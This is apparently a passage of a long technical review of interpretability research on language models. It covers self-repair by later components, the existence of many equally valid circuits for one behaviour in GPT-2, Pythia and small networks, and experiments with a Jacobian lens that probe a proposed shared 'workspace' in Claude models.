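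### How much repair is existing opposition?

The dose measurements give three kinds of evidence that the response existed before any damage. First, 68 of the 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Second, lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that stayed idle until the core failed would more likely have shown a flat line followed by a rise. Third, slopes tended to be steeper when the core's output direction more closely matched the directions that the later component reads, as calculated from the weights alone. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

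The final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, so it isn't the main cause on this task.

They also returned to the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Using 300 pairs of prompts with the names swapped, they changed the dose of two name movers in layer 9 and measured the ten heads of the known circuit in the two layers above. Seven followed the linear pattern, all with negative slopes. One head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and other researchers had already found that it suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Five of the seven were backup heads, but their slopes add up to only −0.31. Much of what happens after the name movers lose their signal therefore seems to be that this one head suppresses less.

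It is less certain that the responses follow a straight line than that they are gradual. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at intermediate doses better than the fitted lines did, so the true responses are slightly curved. They level off beyond a dose of −1. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose these 81 for writing words related to truth or falsity.

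A bigger problem with the word "counterweight" is that a negative slope means only that a component contributes more to the answer when the core contributes less, whether or not the component opposed the answer to begin with. One direction in an attention head of Mistral-7B has an intercept of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the correct verdict by 0.22 logits in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core is neutral. It counts as a counterweight, but "a backup that was already partly active" would be just as accurate. The same may be true of several heads in GPT-2. One of the seven with negative slopes is a name mover, whose role in the circuit is to support the right name.

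The dose experiments are good evidence that later components respond gradually, through connections that are always active, but they don't establish that all of these components were opposing the answer. Weaker opposition explains the Qwen neuron's response and probably that of the late feed-forward blocks in the Hydra experiments. An attention layer that adds more support than before could still be a backup, though perhaps one that is never fully off. Nobody has yet run dose experiments on the model that McGrath and colleagues used, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only one type of question besides the name task.

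### From a small set to a single place

The test can't show that a sufficient set of two to sixteen components is a bottleneck, as a single place where the model decides its answer would be. It sets every possible bypass at that position to zero, so it can't show whether the intact model uses one.

The sets are also spread out, typically across about five layers in Oskin's main model. For the text "When everything is going well then you just", which the model continues with "have", his search found 18 components in layers 1, 8, 9, 10 and 11. One chain runs from an attention channel in layer 1 through a unit in layer 10 to a unit in layer 11 that promotes "have" above every other word. Seven of the 18 are attention channels that bring in information from earlier in the sentence.

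Most components in such a set wouldn't produce the answer alone. Oskin compared the output direction of each contributing component with the direction that would most favour the predicted token. The typical cosine similarity was 0.07, and the strongest contributors averaged about 0.16. The sum of the contributions had a similarity of 0.45. Each component favours a group of related words, and the predicted word scores highest only when the contributions are added together. This doesn't fit well with the idea that one component selects the answer and the others pass it on.

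Between 79% and 100% of the components in a model's sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction, whereas a component that decided every answer would appear in every set. A larger sample would contain more repeats, but these figures make a universal decision component unlikely at this level of detail. Many components could still share a decision stage, because different units in the same few layers could do similar work for different words. The sets do lean towards late layers, with 28% to 76% of their members in the last quarter of the network.

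A small necessary set is better evidence of control, because the test leaves the rest of the model running. In the "have" example, removing a single component from the intact model changed the prediction, so that component passes the control test. However, the model gave "have" a probability of only 33%, and when the leading answer is only slightly ahead, removing one ordinary component that contributes to it can put another answer first. The component might also supply information to several others. In either case, the rest of the model would also help determine the answer.

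Repair makes it harder to identify a locus by ablation. A component may have been important in the intact model even if removing it hardly affects the answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the answer then lies with the layer that normally supports it or with those that take over after its removal. The kind of repair matters to the search for a locus. If a backup head copies the right name from the prompt, it is a second route to the answer, and the component it replaces isn't a bottleneck. If a suppressing head merely suppresses the answer less, it adds no information about which name is right. The answer then needs less support, but it still needs some. In either case, if an answer survives the loss of a component, something else must have been favouring it.

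The core neurons found by Ahmad and colleagues are the strongest single components in any of these studies. In Llama-3-8B, changing one of several hundred thousand neurons, in layer 18, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement removed 53% of the average margin in favour of the correct verdict. Unlike deleting the neuron, this patch also adds support for the wrong verdict. If the margin falls in proportion to the size of the change, setting the neuron to a neutral value would remove only about a quarter of the margin. Even after the full change, the average verdict was still correct, with almost half of the original margin left, although the neuron now supported the wrong one. In the other three models the core was a pair of neurons in different layers, and changing both left 43% to 46% of the margin.

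## If several circuits explain the same answer, can one of them be the place?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. One search might find a small circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and another run of the search might find a different one. If both circuits pass the same tests, we can't tell from those tests which one is the place where the network decides its answer.

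In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is non-identifiable if other, incompatible explanations satisfy the same tests equally well.

### Two circuits that pass the same tests

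Suppose a network has to report whether two switches are in the same position, and it contains two circuits with no parts in common. Circuit P checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are. It outputs "different" if the first is true and the second is false. Circuit Q checks whether only the left switch is on and whether only the right one is. It outputs "different" if either is true. Each output of "different" adds 1 to a total, and each output of "same" subtracts 1. The network then subtracts 1.5 from the total and answers "different" if the result is above zero.

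| Parts left running | Total when the switches match | Total when they differ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −3.5 | +0.5 | 100% |
| Only P | −1.0 | +1.0 | 100% |
| Only Q | −1.0 | +1.0 | 100% |
| Everything except P | −2.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Everything except Q | −2.5 | −0.5 | 50% |

A researcher who finds P will report that it gives every answer correctly by itself, and that accuracy falls to chance without it. Another researcher can truthfully report the same about Q. Each circuit is sufficient because its vote settles the answer when nothing else is running. Each seems necessary because, when it is removed, the other circuit's single vote for "different" can't overcome the constant. The two circuits use different logic, and neither test favours P or Q.

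### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on this kind of task, keeping them small enough to test every candidate circuit. In their main example, a network with two three-unit hidden layers learned XOR, which outputs 1 when two binary inputs differ.

They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them gave every answer correctly. For each of these 85, they looked for logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the activity of the circuit's units, and found an average of 536 valid interpretations.

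The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Researchers wrote down two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units whose states matched the intermediate steps. To check a match, they replaced the units' states with those from another input and compared the network's output with the formula's prediction. Both formulas matched perfectly, and the researchers found 159 places in the network where they fit.

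When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals exaggerate the number of separate mechanisms. The search accepts any circuit that gets every answer right, so adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. It also doesn't account for what the rest of the network does, so a circuit can pass even if the intact network relies on parts outside it. The perfect match with two different formulas is harder to dismiss, because it leaves open which intermediate steps the network takes.

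It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to perform far more than four tasks with the same components. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

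In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the task about John and Mary. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads, feed-forward blocks, the input and the output. The search learns which connections to keep and sets the values carried by the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

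The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and both preferred the right name on every test prompt. Without either one, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The circuits shared only 96 connections, though that is about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of those sizes would share.

The result resembles the example with the switches. If we remove the first circuit, nearly all of the second remains, yet the model fails. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the thousands of connections outside both circuits interfere, as the constant does in that example.

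Over twenty runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Twenty random sets of connections, each as large as one of these circuits, would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 connections were also enough by themselves to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. These results suggest a common core, though Chen and colleagues see the small overlap as evidence against one.

They then reduced the 11 connections to three, which were still right 86.7% of the time. These lead from the input to the first feed-forward block, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The intact model probably doesn't solve the task this way. The middle connection supplies only the head's values, so the head's queries and keys carry no information about the prompt, and the head gives every position equal weight. It can detect only how often each name occurs. "John"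 occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it reads would leave "Mary" ahead. This explanation is consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier classification of the head as a negative name mover.

Removing any one of the three connections from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd, because breaking one connection should be enough to disable a chain.

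Whether the three connections are necessary depends on how broadly the task is defined. When Chen and colleagues excluded them from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when they separated the prompts that mention the answer first ("Mary and John") from those that mention it second ("John and Mary"), they found good circuits for each kind without the three connections.

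Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Many subsets of a long list of contributions have nearly the same sum. Suppose that ten components each add 0.5 to the right answer, and a rival answer starts 2.2 ahead. Any five components are enough to overcome that lead, so there are 252 sufficient sets of five, and for each one the remaining five components are also sufficient. But all these sets belong to one mechanism, a sum of ten parts, so disjoint sufficient sets are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

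They say that their circuits, unlike the backup heads involved in self-repair, are all active in normal operation. The main test can't establish this, because it runs each circuit with everything else set to zero.

A stricter test also leaves fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues used another search method and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number found in at least one of them. The overlap between two runs could be as low as 6% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, but it was never below 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

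### Does a different circuit mean a different computation?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and then had to predict the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth was mixed. The researchers ran three searches per condition on each model, which produced 75 circuits.

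Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models use one computation to copy both rare and more common words, and that the search samples from many equivalent descriptions of it. Repeated searches within one frequency band produced different circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped with the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from one band also worked in place of those from another.

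To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. The tests detected the difference in the six models that used different components for the two rules. However, the tests could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. They also treat each connection as the same at every token position, so they can't distinguish two computations that use the same connections at different positions.

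Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports nearly the opposite for GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the settings of the analysis, such as how to score connections and what to replace the removed ones with, using only options from published software. The typical pair of resulting circuits shared 4% of their connections. For about 60% of prompts, two circuits were either both right or both wrong, which is almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Mahale concludes that these circuits aren't interchangeable.

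The choice of settings also changed where the behaviour seemed to happen. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones, although the model and the task were the same.

| | Copying in Pythia | Names in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words were, and the sample | Seven analysis settings |
| How the search chose connections | Removed them one by one and measured the effect | Estimated their effects from gradients |
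| Size of the comparison | 75 circuits | 7,561 combinations of settings, 3,218 distinct circuits |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 79–99% of the model's own, in the three largest models | 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones |
| Tests of function | Use on other word bands, swapped states | Whether circuits were right on the same prompts |

The circuits' low accuracy probably explains much of their disagreement. A third of the circuits in Mahale's comparison had only ten connections, and those of the least accurate sizes did barely better than guessing. Two circuits with near-chance accuracy won't be right on the same prompts, even if both are fragments of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided gradient-based searches for a similar reason. In their larger models, circuits from one such search recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size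 from the slower method recovered 79% to 99%.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large, accurate circuits, but this doesn't show that they compute the answer differently. Kappa shows whether two circuits fail on the same prompts, which is little evidence of how they reach correct answers. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and make unrelated mistakes, because removing different connections disrupts the model in different ways. They would agree on 90.5% of prompts, and kappa would be zero.

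Mahale's results don't refute the claim that different circuits can describe one computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence on that question, at least for copying. Mahale's study is more informative about how much a reported location depends on the analyst. Part of that dependence may be harmless, because small circuits mostly pointed to late layers and large ones to early layers. If a few late components write the answer and many earlier ones supply their inputs, both reports could describe the same process. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still pointed to different parts of the network, compared with 38% for random sets of connections. A useful next step would be to repeat the Pythia tests on the circuits from this study that solve the task well.

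### Trying every subset of a few components

A search can miss good circuits, but if the list of components is short, researchers can test every subset. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice, so that the right answers are opposite. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt. A subset counted as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs.

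In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set consisted of three heads in layers 7 and 8, and no other set of three from the list passed. He and colleagues repeated the test on five models with the same architecture that differ from each other only in their random seed. In each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient.

This seems to conflict with the nearly separate circuits that Chen et al. found for the same task, but the tests differed. Chen et al. deleted everything outside the circuit, including any support for the wrong name. He et al. left the rest of the model running, counted only heads at the last token and looked for the smallest sufficient set. The best set of four heads in GPT-2 small worked on 98.2% of pairs, so larger sufficient sets exist. The set of three worked on 90.5% and would have failed a 91% threshold.

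The five seed models used different heads, which He and colleagues take as a sign that equally accurate models can have different circuits. However, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer doesn't change the model's output. Layers are easier to compare, and in all five models the pair had one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, so the circuits may be more similar than they look.

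No single head came close to passing in GPT-2 small, where the best worked on 7% of pairs. In the seed models, the best heads worked on 29% to 48%. He and colleagues also tested seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on one to three tasks each. In all 16 combinations of model and task, they ruled out each individual head at the 90% threshold. This is good evidence that no single head at the last token controls these answers, but they didn't test feed-forward blocks or earlier positions in the same way.

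In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of 12 feed-forward neurons in three models with one to two billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question that asks only for the main character. On this and similar questions, replacing all 12 activations made the model prefer the intermediate step to the answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause this on its own.

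Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the answer led the intermediate step by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and so calls this result exploratory.

Addition alone would produce the same pattern. If the neurons' effects add up, two separate subsets can each reverse the answer only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the answer's lead. A group that moves the margin by 6 logits could contain two such subsets when the lead is 2, but not when it is 4. The measured effects were close to additive, with a subset's effect usually slightly smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. So these subsets may well be parts of one summed effect, and their number depends on the size of the lead.

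Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that the model seems to need in order to answer well, but that probably play no part in choosing between answers. Setting them to zero reduced the lead of the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, and their activity was nearly the same for every question.

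### Shared core, redescription or duplication

A model may have a single place where it decides its answer even if several valid circuits explain that answer. The circuits may share a core, describe the same computation in different ways, or be separate mechanisms that do the same job.

If the circuits share a core, the claim "the model decides here" may still be true of that core rather than of a whole circuit. To find a core, researchers can collect many circuits, test the parts they share, and then search again with those parts excluded. But circuits can also share parts for reasons unrelated to the decision. Every circuit has to read the prompt, for example, and the three-connection chain in GPT-2 begins at the input. A core is a candidate for the place where the model decides only if it also passes the control test. Even then, it may be a set of connections spread over several layers,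 as the core in the Pythia models could be.

If the circuits are redescriptions, each is a partial sample of a larger computation, like five of the ten equal components. It would be wrong to say that the model decides in one sample and not in the others, though the larger computation might still sit in a single layer or at a single token. One sign of redescription is that the effect grows steadily as researchers add components, largely regardless of which ones they add. Another is that states are interchangeable between the conditions that produced the different circuits. The Pythia results fit a mixture of redescription and a shared core.

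Real duplicates, such as P and Q, each work out the answer without the other, so neither can be the only place where the network decides. The bottleneck test can detect them. If the switches start out different, we move one so that they match and hold P at its old vote for "different". The total still falls from +0.5 to −1.5 and the answer changes, so the change must have bypassed P. If the switches start out matching, we move one so that they differ and hold P at "same". The total rises from −3.5 to −1.5, but the answer stays "same". Someone who ran only this second test and recorded only the answer would wrongly conclude that everything passes through P. We therefore have to run the test in both directions and measure the margin. Holding both P and Q at their old votes blocks the change completely.

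The nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 could be duplicates, but the fact that each is sufficient in isolation doesn't establish this, because different subsets of the terms in a single sum can also each be sufficient. Even if the circuits are duplicates, the model could still decide its answer in a single place outside them. Both circuits could depend on one earlier result, or pass their answers to one later component that the network needs whichever circuit it uses.

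## Is there a shared stage that answers must pass through?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal "workspace" in Anthropic's Claude models. This is the main candidate for a stage where separate pathways and circuits could converge.

The name comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain conscious awareness. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace. The workspace holds very little at once, so contents compete for entry. Researchers can test whether a language model selects and shares information in this way without settling whether it is conscious.

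### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that affect what a model might say, either immediately or later. Suppose we slightly change the state $h_{l,t}$, at layer $l$ and token position $t$, and let the model finish its computation. The final states at that position and at every later one will shift a little. The Jacobian matrix records how much each number in a final state changes per unit of change in each number of the earlier state. The researchers computed these matrices on a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, then averaged them over the texts, the starting positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

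$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies a state by this matrix and then applies the model's own output step:

$$\text{JLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The J-lens replaces the later layers with their average linear effect, $J_l$, whereas the logit lens leaves out $J_l$ and so skips those layers. The J-lens can also rank a word highly because the model might produce it many tokens later, so a high-ranking word isn't necessarily a candidate for the next token.

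The J-lens averages a state's effects over many texts, which separates what the state generally disposes the model to say from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose that strengthening a direction by one unit raises the score of "Rome" by 0.3 in 30 of 100 texts, and raises the score of "Italy" by 0.9 only in the one text that asks which country Rome is in. The average effects are 0.09 for "Rome" and 0.009 for "Italy", so the J-lens links the direction mainly to "Rome".

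A tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps like this. For one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards (38% of the way through the model). On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the most of these concepts and the tuned lens recovered the fewest. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from its constant term, which is the same for every prompt. These results suggest that a tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it.

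### From word vectors to the J-space

At each layer, the J-lens provides one vector per vocabulary token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors can produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that combine only a few of the vectors, usually no more than 25, without negative coefficients. A state's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space.

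For example, suppose a state has two dimensions and there are three word vectors, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). If we allow only one vector at a time, the J-space consists of three rays. The closest point to the state (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5) on the middle ray, which leaves a remainder of (0.5, −0.5). If we allow two vectors, we can build the state exactly as (1, 0) + (1, 1). The size of the J-space therefore depends on how many vectors we allow, and the researchers call their limit somewhat arbitrary. With the limits they used, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's states.

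### Swapping a silent step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the state pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values at every token position, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

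They repeated this on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap may have worked just because the vector for "ant" already contained some of the answer "6". To check, they swapped the vectors for the answers too. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

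One example comes closer to a decision. The researchers gave Claude a list of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy in one version of the prompt and sad in the other. Both versions then told Claude to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Although both strategies were named in each version, the J-lens mainly showed words for repeating in the happy version and words for switching in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these between the two versions, Claude's answer flipped in both directions.

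In another example, the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line of a couplet, before Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping in "light" for "fight" made Claude write "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme influenced the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this backward planning in Qwen3's couplets. But these swaps covered many positions, so they don't show that the line break alone holds the plan.

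### Does the influence have to pass through the J-space?

These swaps don't rule out other routes to the output, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for other routes on two tasks. In the first, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered 90 questions with an intermediate step. For each concept, they obtained a vector by averaging ordinary states, without using the J-lens. They split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each part separately.

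| What they swapped | New item among the top five (naming task) | New answer ranked first (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component only | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder only | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. The last row reports a form of bottleneck test, in which very little bypassed the J-space.

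The result for the naming task follows partly from how the J-lens vector is defined, though. The vector for "Rugby" is by definition a direction that raises the score of "Rugby", and near the end of the network it is almost the same as the output vector. Holding its value fixed throughout the network would therefore stop the score from rising by any route. The swap also doesn't show where Claude originally chose the sport, because adding a vector that promotes "Rugby" could change the answer even if Claude had made its choice somewhere else. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues instead that replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" would have had no effect if the J-space merely recorded a decision made elsewhere.

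The two-step questions provide better evidence because the researchers fixed the values for the intermediate concept, such as China, rather than for the answer. But they fixed every word in that concept's J-space component, up to 25 words. If those words included "Beijing" on a question about China's capital, the researchers would have fixed the answer too.

Swapping the J-space component also failed on 39% of the two-step questions. Some of these failures probably come from the lens, which has vectors only for single tokens and so can't represent a name like "Tchaikovsky" with one vector. The researchers could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with another method, which builds vectors for whole words, and this changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. In other cases, the model may have used a route outside the J-space.

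### What Claude can do without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers. When they used the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences were acceptable English, and finding answers in a passage. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, analogies, summaries and poetry. Its performance on maths problems dropped less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

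Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but the results on recall are mixed. The multiple-choice scores barely changed, while scores on a trivia test that requires written answers fell below Haiku's. Claude may need the J-space less when it only has to recognise the right answer.

The suppression experiment also can't show that Claude selects its answers outside the J-space. To avoid deleting the answer, the researchers kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, these tokens would normally include the option letters, so Claude could still have picked a letter within the J-space. The scores show only that Claude didn't need the contents the researchers removed.

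A more targeted experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. On a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's internal states at the question's tokens. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it. However, when continuing the passage, Claude could have taken the language from the passage itself, where the researchers hadn't changed the states.

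An experiment on line lengths avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages. The same information can therefore affect the output with or without the J-space, depending on the task, which is strong evidence against a single stage that all outputs pass through.

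### More than half of the network

The J-space seems to work as a shared stage from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers, the J-lens's readings are mostly noise. Within this range, they are often abstract concepts that persist over several tokens, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. In one experiment, Claude had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained the word "crookedly". Halfway through that word, "orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and then "edly" replaced it in the final layers.

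In ordinary text, the J-lens's top words rarely match Claude's next token until those final layers. So before then, the J-space often holds concepts that could affect what Claude says, rather than the next word itself. Gurnee and colleagues compare the final layers to the motor system, but they acknowledge that they chose the boundary after examining the data and have no principled definition of it. The start of the band is also uncertain, because the J-lens may fail to read the early layers.

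Different layers within the band do different work. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, 21 ranked first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths matter to the calculation.

Another experiment used 63 sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and a visit to the Louvre. Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" at layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely on both tasks. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different country. The earlier vectors therefore help suppress the word and the later ones help produce it, so treating them as one place because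 the J-lens gives them the same label would be misleading.

### Several contents at once

The J-space can hold more than one candidate answer, so an answer can enter it without having been chosen. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position within the band, though several of them may belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read were present at each comma, counting any word that appeared at any layer in the band. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

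When the words all belonged to one category, the J-lens soon showed nearly the whole list of 80, including words that Claude hadn't read yet. After "shark" alone, it showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, to comment on the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suggest that the contents are best understood as a single "state of mind" or context.

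Their interpretation fits the list experiments and suggests that the J-space selects topics more strictly than answers. For example, while Claude was silently counting the characters in a line of 40, the J-lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These are rival answers within one topic, so an answer can be in the J-space without Claude having chosen it.

Competition also seems to depend on the task. Claude could keep citrus fruits and farm animals in the J-space together while copying a sentence. When one appeared at a token, the other did too in 46% of cases, close to the 53% in a shuffled control. When Claude had to think about a concept and solve an arithmetic problem, the two appeared at the same token in 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. The arithmetic answer also appeared prominently in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

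### Is there anything like ignition?

Global workspace theory predicts a sharp transition, called ignition, when information enters the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache describe ignition in the human brain as activity that suddenly amplifies itself about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, then spreads and persists. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't, with few intermediate responses. A similar transition in a language model would be a good candidate for the moment when the model selects one possibility.

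Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition remained to be fully demonstrated, and suggested testing inputs of varying strength. Gurnee and colleagues later ran a related test with ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries:

$$e_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

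The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured the state's position on the line from the state for pure B (0) to the state for pure A (1). In the early layers, the position matched the mixture, so 40% of A gave a value of roughly 0.4. From about layer 38, the state lay close to one country or the other and switched between them at a certain value of $\alpha$. Even at the mixture that was most ambiguous on average, most sentences ended up near one of the two countries. The main measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the lens can't have created the effect.

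This is good evidence that the network resolves an ambiguity before it answers. However, the choice is about which country the sentence mentions, and the mixed embeddings never occur in ordinary text. The switch is also sharp as $\alpha$ changes but gradual across layers, since the range of mixtures that produced intermediate states narrowed between about layers 21 and 42, a fifth of the network. A series of layers that each slightly amplified the difference between the two countries would produce the same pattern without any single layer making the choice.

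The J-space component sharpened somewhat earlier than the rest of the state, but the rest sharpened too, so the experiment doesn't show that the two countries compete for entry to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed resembles ignition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache see the new results as signs of a system with limited capacity, but think it is unclear whether its limits are like those of the human workspace.

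### A shared format or a shared place?

The best evidence that different computations read the same representation comes from an experiment that swapped one country for another. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have affected at most one answer. But the researchers made the swap at every token position over a band of layers, so it would have changed separate copies too if they all used the same direction. The experiment therefore shows that different computations use a shared format, but they may still read it in different places.

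The swap worked better for some subjects than others. Across four categories, with four kinds of question each, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the J-lens misses.

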